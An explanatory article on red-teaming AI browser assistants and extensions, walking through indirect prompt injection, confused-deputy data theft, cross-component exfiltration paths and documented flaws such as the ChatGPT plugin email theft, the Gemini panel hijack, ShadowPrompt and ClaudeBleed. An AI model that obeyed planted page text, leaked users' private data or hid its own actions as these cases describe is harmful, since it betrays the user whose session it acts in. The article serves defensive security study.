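# Red-teaming AI assistants combined with browser extensions and multimodal chat

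## Browser assistants, extensions and the rules that keep them apart

A browser assistant is an AI model connected to a web browser so that it can read pages and, in many products, act on them. The user types a request into a panel beside the page, and the model either answers from the page or clicks, types and moves between sites for the user. The assistant shares the browser with pages written by strangers, accounts the user has signed in to, and extensions, which are add-on programs that run with permissions the user grants at installation.

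Red-teaming means attacking a system, with consent, to find its faults before someone hostile does. Browsers had rules for keeping their components separate long before AI models were added, and people who red-team browser assistants test which of those rules still hold when a model reads and acts across those components.

### The products and their three forms

By late 2026 the main products were Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and the ChatGPT extension. The first three come built into a browser. Google puts Gemini in a side panel that works from the user's open tabs. Its auto browse function, whose launch 9to5Google (2026) covered in January, clicks buttons, fills in forms and navigates websites, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*. Microsoft builds Copilot into Edge in a similar way, and Perplexity, an AI search company, makes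 the Comet browser around its assistant. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, a trade-press article of August 2026, treated Copilot and Comet as continuing products.

Claude in Chrome and the ChatGPT product are extensions that users add to an existing browser. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, Claude's extension is available only to paying subscribers and only in Google Chrome on a computer. OpenAI greatly upgraded its extension in mid-October 2026. Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* that the extension could now compare information across open tabs. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, it can also take control of tabs to send messages, fill in forms and download files, and it also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera.

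The remaining form is the plain chatbot in an ordinary tab, which can't see other tabs and works from what the user pastes or uploads. Google tells its customers that Gemini in Chrome differs from the Gemini website. The distinction is easy to miss. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, points out that Chrome's panel loads the same Gemini web application as a tab does. Chrome treats the application as an ordinary website in the tab, but connects it to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone in the panel.

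Many findings from 2025 and 2026 involve ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in that no longer exists. OpenAI launched it on 21 October 2025 and announced in July 2026 that it would retire it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. A later notice, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms the retirement and the end of updates but gives no date. IBTimes Australia and other press outlets reported that the browser stopped working on the planned day. OpenAI directed users to its desktop app and its Chrome extension, but results about Atlas do not automatically apply to these successors. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) listed file downloads among the things the Atlas agent could not do, while the extension can download files.

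### One request, from the panel to the server and back

When a user opens the Gemini panel in Chrome, the browser shares the current tab by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. The user can add up to ten more open tabs, each of which then shows a glowing underline. Gemini collects the address and content of every shared page, and Google acknowledges in its privacy help that some of this content "might not be visible to you". If the page is a Google Doc, Gemini may also fetch the entire document directly from the user's Google Workspace account, so a request to "summarise this page" can draw on more than the tab displays.

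Claude in Chrome reads pages partly by taking screenshots of the tabs it is working in. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation. A bank balance shown beside an article would be included too.

The request, the page text, the images and any earlier messages or tool results make up the context, which is everything the model has to work from. This context goes to the company's servers, where the model runs. For a summary, the servers just send back text and the panel displays it.

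A request such as "put these ingredients in my basket" takes more rounds. The model replies with a tool call, a structured instruction that names an action and a target, such as clicking a button or typing text into a field. Software in the browser carries it out, captures the changed page and sends the new capture to the model, which chooses the next step. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes this cycle from experience of running a commercial browser agent. The details of the cycle matter for security because they determine what the model receives. A screenshot shows layout well, but models misjudge small, crowded targets such as the days in a calendar. Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page for screen readers. In Vardanyan's example, a form field that took over 100 lines of page code shrinks to two short entries, each with a reference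 number that the model can cite in a tool call. However, many sites leave buttons unlabelled, and the tree may not show that a dialog box covers the controls beneath it. Vardanyan therefore combines screenshots with the tree. With either source, the model works from a version of the page that may differ from what the user sees.

The assistant doesn't need a separate account for any of this. When someone signs in to a website, the site stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests so that the site can recognise the user. The browser sends the same cookie whether the user or the assistant clicks. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that when Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, works through the local browser, it can access every site the user can, including those where the user is signed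 in. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for letting Codex, the company's coding agent, work on signed-in sites, and lists Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce as examples.

Google states that its password manager does not share passwords with Gemini in Chrome, and 1Password can fill in a login for Claude without revealing it to the model. These arrangements keep credentials out of the model's context, but they don't limit what the assistant can do in a session that is already open. Using a browser without the user's cookies does limit this. OpenAI includes such a browser in its desktop app, with separate state, for public pages and development work. Atlas had a logged-out mode for the same reason.

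The makers also leave some steps to the user, but they differ on which ones. When auto browse launched, 9to5Google reported that the user had to authorise the use of saved credentials and personally press the button to buy or post. By default, OpenAI's extension asks before it interacts with each new website. Claude's side panel starts in a mode that approves actions automatically and asks the user only when Anthropic's screening finds something that needs approval.

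### Origins and the same-origin policy

An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, which are roughly the connection type, the site's name and a numbered channel on it. Browsers treat two pages as related only if all three match, so a bank's main site and its customer forum on another subdomain have different origins.

The same-origin policy stops a page of one origin from reading the data of another. This matters so much because the browser may attach the user's cookie to a request for a bank's site even when an unrelated page prompted the request. The policy may still let the request go out, but it stops the unrelated page's script from reading the reply, which could contain the user's account statement. Similarly, a newspaper's page can display an advertisement from another origin in a frame, but neither can read the other's contents. Chrome reinforces the policy with Site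 Isolation, which runs different sites in separate operating-system processes, so that a page that escapes its own restrictions should still be unable to reach another site's data.

These rules govern scripts in pages, not the user, who can read a figure in an e-mail and type it into a form on another site. A browser assistant can do the same, reading from one origin and writing into another without any page's script crossing a boundary. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes for Google's security team that an unrestricted agent, once an attacker has compromised it, creates "effectively a Site Isolation bypass" and exposes the user's signed-in sites to data theft. The same-origin policy still holds between pages, and a hostile page still cannot read a bank's page without the assistant's help, so Notebookcheck overstates the case when it writes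 that agentic browsers dismantle the policy.

### What an extension may do, and to whom

Browser extensions have more privileges than web pages. Each extension declares the permissions it requires, and the user accepts them at installation, usually all at once. Anthropic lists fifteen for Claude in Chrome and gives a reason for each. Many are mundane, such as playing a notification sound or learning the size of the screen. The more powerful ones let the extension read text on web pages, control the browser through its debugging interface (which Claude uses to click, type and take screenshots) and exchange data with other programs on the computer. Chrome may ask the user to let OpenAI's extension "read and change all your data on all websites" and access the browsing history from every signed-in device.

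OpenAI adds its own confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites to the permissions that Chrome enforces. OpenAI's software enforces these narrower rules, and if that software has a fault, the extension still has every permission the user granted at installation.

To work on a page, an extension usually places a content script in it. This script can read the page's text, detect what the user types, and add or remove elements. Chrome keeps the content script's variables separate from those of the page's own scripts, but both work on the same visible document. The content script sends what it collects to the extension's background part, which has its own origin and most of the extension's powers. Some extensions can also intercept and change traffic between the browser and a website, and Unit 42 gives ad blockers as the everyday example. An extension with permission for a chatbot's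 website can therefore change that website in an ordinary tab, which Unit 42 regards as intended behaviour.

Extensions are separated from one another much more strictly. Each runs in its own partition and can receive messages from another extension only if its developer has written code to accept them. An extension also may not take control of the browser's own components. Many extensions come from small, little-known developers, and some change hands. Unit 42 reports cases in which criminals bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent malicious versions to people who had already installed them. If extensions could control one another, an untrustworthy one could use the powers of the most powerful one installed.

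Which of these barriers protects an assistant depends on whether it runs in an extension or is built into the browser. An assistant in an extension relies on the partition between extensions and on its developer being careful about which messages it accepts. A built-in assistant relies on the barrier around the browser's own components, which has failed at least once. Until Google fixed the flaw in January 2026, an extension with basic permissions could take over the Gemini panel.

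### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Origins and permissions control who may read or change which data, regardless of what the data means. A language model, however, takes its directions from text, and it receives the user's request and the page's text in the same context. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the chat places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary-looking to-do list or email with invisible text that directs Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. Images can carry instructions too.

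Parker names third-party frames and user reviews among the places where hostile text can appear, so a reputable shop's website can deliver the attack without the owner's knowledge. He also concedes that a model exposed to untrusted web content is "inherently vulnerable" to the attack, even though Google trains Gemini on known attacks and directs it to prioritize the user's instructions over the page's.

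The damage comes from the authority the model holds at that moment. Computer security has had a name for this since Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

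A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use that authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's compiler worked as its programmers had intended, but when it opened a file, it could not specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. With a browser assistant, the signed-in session corresponds to the compiler's directory permission, and the planted text corresponds to the file name. An extension without permission to read the user's mail can exploit the assistant in the same way if it can get the assistant to read the mail.

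The comparison is imperfect because the newer problem looks harder. The file name arrived as data, in a place reserved for data, and checking the user's own rights to that file would have prevented the overwriting. The model's context has no comparably firm line between data and commands. The model has to infer which sentences are commands from their wording and from any markers the maker has added, and an attacker can write text designed to mislead it.

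### What red-teaming means here

To test a browser assistant, a red team builds its own hostile page, e-mail or extension, normally using test accounts, and then gives the assistant an everyday request that exposes it to the attack. The testers define in advance what counts as harm, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause that harm.

Google has automated much of its red-teaming for Chrome. According to Parker, the team starts with attacks written by security researchers, expands them with language models, and runs them against the agent on sandboxed sites, so that engineers get a new attack success rate whenever they change the system. The team prioritizes attacks delivered through social-media posts and advertisements, which reach many people, and attacks that cause lasting harm, such as payments and leaked credentials. Anthropic relies on human researchers who continuously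 probe Claude in Chrome, and it takes part in external challenges. OpenAI reported thousands of hours of focused red-teaming when it launched Atlas, but said in the same post that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. Security firms also publish their own findings, often while selling a related product. For example, Unit 42's account of the Gemini panel flaw recommends Palo Alto Networks' browser as protection against such attacks. A commercial interest does not make a finding wrong, and Google reproduced this flaw before fixing it. A finding that no vendor or independent researcher has reproduced rests on the word of the firm that published it.

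## How joining sound components opens a new attack path

A browser assistant can leak the user's bank balance even if a team has tested every component and found no fault. Such a leak follows a cross-component path, which is a route from attacker to harm that exists only when two or more components are combined. Browser assistants are prone to these paths because the results of all their tools go into one context, so text from a stranger's page can influence what the model does with data from the user's accounts.

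### Three tools and one shared context

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quick test for systems at risk in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Even a tool that can load an image or show the user a link to click can pass on stolen data, because the web address itself can contain the data. Willison was still applying the label to new products in 2026, as *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* shows.

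Suppose an assistant has three tools. A page summariser reads the page in the current tab and returns a short text. A balance reader fetches the user's account balance from the bank. A link opener opens an address in a new tab and returns nothing to the model. No single tool has all three capabilities, but the assistant does because the tools share a context.

| | Untrusted content | Private data | Outward channel |
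|---|---|---|---|
| Page summariser | yes | no | no |
| Balance reader | no | yes | no |
| Link opener | no | no | yes |
| Shared context | yes | yes | yes |

The summariser, the balance reader and the link opener each pass when tested alone. A tester who plants hostile text in a page gets, at worst, a misleading summary. Another tester confirms that the balance reader contacts only the bank and shows the balance only to its owner. The link opener opens exactly the address it receives and, when run alone, has no private data to leak.

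The maker then connects them to one model. The user opens a recipe and asks for a summary, and a comment that an attacker left under the recipe enters the context with the rest of the page. If the model mistakes the comment for a request, it calls the balance reader, which adds the balance to the same context. The model then writes an address on the attacker's server that includes the balance, the link opener opens it, and the attacker finds the balance in the server's log. No tool has malfunctioned, but each test relied on an assumption that no longer holds: that only a person would read the summary, that a request for the balance came from the user, and that an address would contain nothing secret.

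The same system can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow for each tool that moves data from one place to another:

```
attacker's page --(summariser)--> shared context --(link opener)--> attacker's server

^

|
                                 (balance reader)

|
                                   bank account
```

A component test checks one data flow, and the maker intended every flow in this system. The theft needs a path from the bank account through the assistant's context to the attacker's server, which exists only because the flows meet in that context. The flow from the attacker's page carries no secret, but it brings in the text that triggers the other two tools. To find the path, testers need a composition test, which attacks the connected system and compares the result with tests of its parts.

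The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of tools. Suppose an assistant has five tools that can bring in hostile content, five that read private data and five that can send data out. Testing each tool separately takes 15 tests, but there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to combine one tool of each kind. One more tool that reads private data adds one component test and 25 combinations.

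Willison's test identifies systems from which an attacker could steal data, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. As he notes, the models do not behave the same way every time. A single tool can also create the danger. His example is a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting site, built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI models. It could read the user's private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes. A thorough test of that one tool could have found the problem.

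Willison worries more about users who combine tools from different makers. He had counted well over a dozen products with such flaws since 2023, and the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. But no vendor can do this for a combination the user puts together.

### The older result on secure systems

Computer scientists encountered this problem decades earlier, when they designed military computers that held both secret and public data. They wanted a guarantee called noninterference, which means that nothing a user with access to secrets does can affect what a user without that access sees. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that each have this guarantee can produce a system that lacks it.

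UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), from a computer-security course, gives a small example in which three programs, Hughie, Louie and Dewey, exchange messages through buffers. Hughie reads a secret bit but has no output, so it cannot reveal the bit. Louie and Dewey have no input, so they have no secret to reveal. Taken separately, all three satisfy noninterference.

When the three programs are connected, Louie and Dewey each send Hughie two messages through their own buffer. Louie then writes 0 to a public output, and Dewey writes 1. Each buffer holds only one message, so neither program can send its second message until Hughie collects the first. If the secret bit is 0, Hughie collects Louie's message, which lets Louie send its second message and write 0 while Dewey is stuck waiting. If the bit is 1, Hughie collects Dewey's message and the public output becomes 1. Anyone who can see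 the public output then knows the secret, although Hughie never sent a message, because Hughie controlled which program could continue by choosing which buffer to empty.

Later work narrowed the cause to feedback, where a system's output returns to it as input. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) found that the security properties it studied generally survived when systems ran side by side or passed data in one direction along a chain, but generally did not survive feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it with feedback. Browser assistants run on feedback because each tool result shapes the next tool call.

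Some stricter properties still hold after any such connection. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which a combined system has whenever all its parts have it. According to the UC Davis lecture, another composable property, strong noninterference, is so strict that it rules out some obviously safe systems, such as one that only copies public data into a secret file.

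These theorems apply to browser assistants only in part, because they concern programs with exact specifications, and nobody has such a specification for a large language model. The three tools in the example also never had noninterference, since the balance reader exists to bring private data into the context. So the theory shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but it can't be used to predict which assistants will leak. The US government's National Computer Security Center drew the practical conclusion for people who build trusted systems from approved products. Its *Turning Multiple Evaluated Products Into Trusted Systems* warned that combining different products "composes a totally new security environment".

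### ChatGPT's plugins in 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services such as travel search. According to *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), ChatGPT put the description of each plugin the user enabled into the model's context. The model used these descriptions to decide which plugin to call and what data to send. Plugins from unrelated companies could therefore affect one another without communicating directly.

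When the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT read a web page, text on the page made it search for flights through the Expedia plugin. He then built an attack that stole private data, described in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The victim asked ChatGPT to read a hostile page with a browsing plugin such as WebPilot. Text on the page led ChatGPT to fetch the victim's latest email through Zapier, a service that connects to mail and many other accounts. ChatGPT summarised the email and had the browsing plugin open a web address that contained the summary.

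WebPilot provided the untrusted content and the channel for sending data out, while Zapier provided the private data. Willison (*Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, 19 May 2023) called the attack the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Zapier wrongly treated a call from ChatGPT as a request from the user, when ChatGPT was acting on a stranger's text. Rehberger called ChatGPT a confused deputy for this reason. Zapier promptly added a confirmation step that required authentication. Rehberger explained that authentication was needed because an attacker who controlled ChatGPT could also make it click a simple confirmation link in the chat.

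Zapier's fix did not protect other plugins. When Rehberger examined the store for Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, 51 of the 445 approved plugins used OAuth, a standard way for users to let one service act in their account at another. He tried a few and found more that were vulnerable to the same kind of attack, including some that let an attacker steal secrets or run code on remote machines. By then OpenAI had said in its guidance that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Rehberger found that it did not seem to enforce this.

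One of the vulnerable plugins was Chat with Code, which could act in a user's GitHub account. A Reddit user then reported that ChatGPT had posted a GitHub issue unprompted while the Chat with Code and Link Reader plugins were both enabled. The post appears to have been an accident. Rehberger's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, published on Embrace The Red, recounts that the report reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum, and that OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours later.

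Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner surveyed the store more systematically, reading the files that described 268 plugins from June 2023 and trying out the suspicious ones. They found 12 plugins that could capture requests meant for another plugin, for example by offering the same function under a similar description. Another 14 could capture requests on a whole topic, and two could influence the requests that other plugins received. The researchers counted plugins capable of this behaviour but did not mount attacks, and they caution that some cases may be bugs or poor design.

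When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI answered that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers told OpenAI they disagreed. They also learned that a plugin maker had reported a problem to OpenAI that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it. It is usually clear who should fix a faulty component, but here the plugin maker couldn't repair the connection, and OpenAI, which could, did not regard it as a security problem. OpenAI has since replaced plugins with a similar feature called Actions.

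### Trail of Bits' model of the browser

In January 2026 Trail of Bits, a firm that sells security assessments, published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which models these paths for browsers. It divides the system into four trust zones. A trust zone is a part of the system whose data and commands deserve the same degree of trust. The first is the chat context, which contains the conversation and the assistant's local state. The second is the third-party servers that run the model. The third is the browsing origins, which are the websites the user visits. Each website is a separate zone with its own private data. The fourth is the external network, which is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages and documents.

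A tool moves data from one zone to another, and Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes:

- INJECTION brings untrusted text into the chat context, as when a tool fetches a web page or the user attaches a PDF.
- CTX_IN, short for "context in", brings private data into the chat context from a website or the browsing history.
- REV_CTX_IN, or "reverse context in", uses the contents of the chat to change something on the user's side, such as which account is signed in.
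- CTX_OUT, or "context out", sends data from the chat to the external network. Any tool that can make a web request can do this.

INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT closely match Willison's three capabilities. REV_CTX_IN extends the model to attacks that harm the user without stealing anything at that moment.

Trail of Bits compares many of its results with two old attacks on websites. In cross-site scripting, a website treats an attacker's text as code, and the visitor's browser runs it. The attack is "reflected" if the text arrives in a link the victim opens, and "persistent" if the site stores the text and shows it to other users. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is signed in.

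| Crossings | What Trail of Bits achieved | Its comparison |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | False answers | Reflected scripting |
| INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Leaked chat | Reflected scripting |
| INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Leaked data from the site that carried the attack | Persistent scripting |
| INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Leaked data from another site | Request forgery |
| INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | Unwanted login, polluted history | None given |

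To get the false answers, the testers planted text in a PDF and a GitHub file. An assistant that read the text claimed Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommended an invented company that supposedly made AI training a hundred times cheaper. The planted text also made the assistant describe the document as harmless when the user asked for a summary, so the user had little chance of noticing.

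When the assistant had a way to send data out, similar text could make it open a web address that contained details from the chat. Limits on the web tools did not reliably prevent this. The testers also got data out through a tool restricted to approved sites and through ordinary web searches.

To reach data outside the chat, they had the assistant load a page from a service where the user was signed in, extract the user's name and send it out. Because the assistant's requests carried the user's cookies, the service responded as it would to the user. In a variant, the assistant searched for nearby restaurants and inferred the user's city from the personalised results. The search engine never explicitly displayed the location, so a tester looking only for stored personal data could easily miss this leak.

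The Instagram demonstration used only one website. The testers sent the user a direct message with a hidden purpose, and the user asked the assistant to summarise the Instagram page or the latest message. The assistant followed the instructions in the message and leaked contact names or snippets of other conversations. Trail of Bits does not list CTX_IN for this case, presumably because the user's request had already brought the assistant to the private page. All three of Willison's capabilities are still present. Any site that shows users one another's text could carry the attack, and the firm names Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia among others.

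The unwanted login began with a page containing a sign-in link for the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. A user who mistook the account for their own would expose anything they entered there to the attacker. Some browsers also recorded the assistant's page visits in the user's history, so an attacker could fill that history with visits to illegal content.

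Trail of Bits does not name the browsers it tested because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor agree on when to publish. Its demonstrations show that the attack paths existed in several products, but without the names, outsiders can't check the findings against particular products or learn whether the vendors fixed them. The firm also gives no attack success rates. It blames inadequate isolation between the zones, and its main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to assistants.

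### Only web bugs, or only prompt injection?

These attacks have the same cause as request forgery, an older web attack. In both, an attacker acts through the user's browser session, and Trail of Bits calls its cross-site leak "functionally identical" to request forgery. The effect, however, is greater with an assistant. In ordinary request forgery, the same-origin policy stops the hostile page from reading the reply, so attackers mostly use the method to change things, such as an account's settings. An assistant, however, reads the reply and can pass it on.

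The usual fixes do not work here either. Websites defend against request forgery by putting a secret value in their own pages, which a forged request lacks. An assistant that opens the page the way a user does also receives that value. In the Instagram demonstration, the site correctly displayed the message as text and ran no script, so an Instagram engineer looking for a scripting bug would find nothing to fix.

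The other objection, that all of this is just prompt injection, holds for the false answers, which need only planted text and a model that treats it as true. In the other attacks, prompt injection explains how the attacker gets in but not how much damage follows. If the assistant had no other tools, the hostile comment under the recipe could only spoil a summary. The repairs also broke the attack path without making a model better at recognising planted text. Zapier changed its confirmation step, and most of the vendors on Willison's list closed an outward channel.

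Some cases involve no prompt injection in Willison's original sense, the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. The Chat with Code incident apparently had no attacker. The extension that could take over Chrome's Gemini panel gained the panel's powers without having to mislead the model. In ShadowPrompt, an attack on Claude's Chrome extension, a web page could submit requests through a channel meant for trusted senders.

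Both objections are still a useful check on how widely people apply the idea of a cross-component path. If the model itself counts as a component, almost every attack on an assistant needs two components, and the term distinguishes nothing. A more useful check is to keep the model and remove one tool or extension at a time. If the harm is still possible with only one left, a test of that component should have found it. The GitHub tool could cause harm without another tool, but the email theft of 2023 required both WebPilot and Zapier, so a test of either plugin alone would have missed it.

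## Taking over the assistant's command channel

The 2023 email theft worked because ChatGPT wrongly treated a stranger's text as the user's request. Other attacks don't depend on that error, because the attacker takes over the channel that carries the user's or vendor's instructions to the assistant and sends their own through it.

### How a web page comes to command the browser

Forever Security, which markets security services to businesses, calls the model on the vendor's servers the "brain" of a browser assistant and the component that carries out its actions in the browser the "body". The body can do things an ordinary web page can't, and it accepts commands from one trusted web page, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). That page is gemini.google.com for Chrome and perplexity.ai for Comet.

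This design assumes that the vendor wrote everything the trusted page sends. But an extension with permission for that page can add code to it. Messages from that code reach the browser component from the vendor's address, so the component acts on them.

The browser provides the component with reliable information about which origin a message came from. However, an origin identifies the page where code is running, not who wrote the code. A component that trusts an origin accepts every message from that address. To verify the sender, it would have to check which program or person produced the message.

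Forever Security calls this kind of attack "prompt forcing". The attacker submits a complete request in the user's place, and can follow it with others, instead of planting text in a page and hoping that the model will follow it. Directing a model to prioritise the user's instructions over the page's, as Google does with Gemini, then helps the attacker. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, concludes that the model's guardrails never treat the attack as untrusted content. The guardrails can still make a model refuse a request that would be harmful from anyone, and Claude refused or hesitated in two of the cases below.

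These cases involve a privileged component, unlike the related Man-in-the-Prompt attack, in which an extension writes into the page of an ordinary chatbot. Gispan describes that attack in *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack*.

### The Gemini panel in Chrome

The Gemini web application has special access to the computer when it runs in Chrome's side panel, but not in an ordinary tab. Unit 42 found that an extension with basic permissions could add code to the application in the panel, just as it could in a tab, and that this code had the application's special access.

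In its report to Google, Unit 42 showed that an extension could start the camera and microphone without the user's consent, access local files and folders, and take screenshots of any site with an encrypted connection. The extension could also show a phishing page inside the panel, where users have more reason to trust it because the panel is part of the browser.

Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* explains that the researchers sent Chrome the commands that the Gemini application normally sends, and Chrome carried them out. Training the model to recognise hostile text would not have prevented this, because the attack didn't have to influence Gemini's answers. Chrome treated code in the panel as Google's because the panel had loaded Google's page.

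Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix on 5 January 2026, in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of known security flaws, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10. This case has the strongest outside confirmation of any in this group.

Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, described the flaw in March 2026 under the name GlicJack. Forever Security later counted it among the five BragJack findings. The CVE number, GlicJack and the Chrome part of BragJack therefore all refer to the same flaw.

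### ShadowPrompt and the trusted subdomains

An attacker needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser to take over the Gemini panel, but ShadowPrompt, which targeted Claude's Chrome extension, required only that the victim visit a website. Koi, a firm that sells software for monitoring extensions, found that any site could send requests to Claude's extension as if the user had written them. By Koi's count, the extension had more than three million users.

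The attack combined faults in the code of two companies. Anthropic's extension had a channel that let the company's own pages start a demonstration for new users. The extension accepted requests through this channel from every subdomain of claude.ai (a wildcard rule). One subdomain hosted code from Arkose Labs, which supplies CAPTCHAs. An outdated Arkose component still online there had a cross-site scripting flaw that let other websites run code on the subdomain. A hostile site could load the component invisibly and use it to send Claude a request from an address that the extension trusted.

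Koi's video shows a website stealing an access token for the victim's Google account, which gives lasting access to Gmail, Drive and contacts. The attack required no click or approval from the victim. Koi adds that an attacker could also have exported the victim's chat history or sent email in the victim's name.

The extension accepted requests only from Anthropic's own addresses, but Anthropic wrongly assumed it could vouch for all the code on those addresses, even though a supplier had written some of it. A tester who examined only the extension might have thought this restriction was safe, while one who examined only the CAPTCHA component would have found a scripting flaw on a puzzle site, with no obvious route to anyone's email.

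Koi says it reported the problem on 26 December 2025 and that Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version that accepted these requests only from the exact address claude.ai, and Koi found that its attack no longer worked. Koi advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later.

Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed. Either the extension update or a fix on the CAPTCHA side was enough to break the attack path, but only the CAPTCHA fix could protect users who had not updated, because it required no action from them. Koi reported the scripting flaw to Arkose Labs, the CAPTCHA provider, on 3 February, and Arkose fixed it on 19 February. Koi found nothing left to exploit in its final test on 24 February.

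### ClaudeBleed and the missing check on the sender

The new rule blocked the CAPTCHA subdomain but still allowed every script running on claude.ai itself, including any placed there by an extension. In April 2026 LayerX, a browser-security firm since acquired by Akamai, showed that such an extension could give Claude arbitrary commands, an attack that became known as ClaudeBleed.

According to LayerX, Anthropic's extension trusted messages from claude.ai but could not tell whether Anthropic's own scripts or another developer's extension had sent them. A stricter list of trusted addresses fixed ShadowPrompt, where the extension had trusted the wrong address, but no such list could have helped here because the messages came from the correct one.

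LayerX's test extension had Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email in the user's name and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. In another demonstration, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an external address and then deleted the sent message. LayerX describes Claude as a confused deputy because the test extension had no access of its own to those accounts.

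The attack worked only for extensions that could run a script on claude.ai, so not every installed extension was a danger, even though the firm stresses that its extension had no declared permissions. *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (The Hacker News, 2026) therefore advises users to review extensions that can read or change data on that site.

Claude refused some requests. For example, it consistently refused to share an organisation's Drive files with outsiders until LayerX altered what the model saw on the page. Claude also asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the confirmation was not tied to a verified user and a specific action, so it did not reliably protect the user.

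LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that the submission was "a duplicate of a prior report tracking the same issue" and that a coming release would remove the affected part of the extension. This reply, as LayerX quotes it, is the main outside confirmation of the flaw and implies that someone else had found it earlier. Press accounts such as Shrivastava's *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* repeat LayerX's claims without testing them.

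Version 1.0.70 followed on 6 May. According to LayerX, Anthropic had left the channel in place and added approval steps for actions such as navigating to a site or summarising a page. These approvals appeared in Claude's side panel, which another extension can't operate directly. They didn't protect users who had chosen the mode in which Claude acts without asking. LayerX reported that an attacker could also start a session without the new approvals for other users. It called the fix partial because the extension still didn't check who was sending the commands.

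LayerX's statement that attackers can still exploit the flaw describes version 1.0.70, not necessarily the current one. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic made a further change in May that limited outside callers to choosing from nine fixed tasks instead of submitting their own text. This stopped them from sending arbitrary commands, but it still didn't verify who was choosing the task.

### Clicks that no person made

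Manifold Security, another security firm, examined what remained. Three of the nine tasks were practice exercises for new users, and three worked with the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow websites. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and its comments, and calendar.

The extension started a task when it detected a click on a certain part of the claude.ai page. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check this, so another extension with access to claude.ai could fake the click and start one of the tasks. Anthropic had limited what a caller could request, but the extension still treated the click as proof that the user had made the request.

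The consequences depended on the user's settings. By default at the time, Claude asked for approval before reading anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. For users who let Claude act without asking, the task ran immediately, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6. Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail* overstates the risk by suggesting that users in general could lose data without approving anything.

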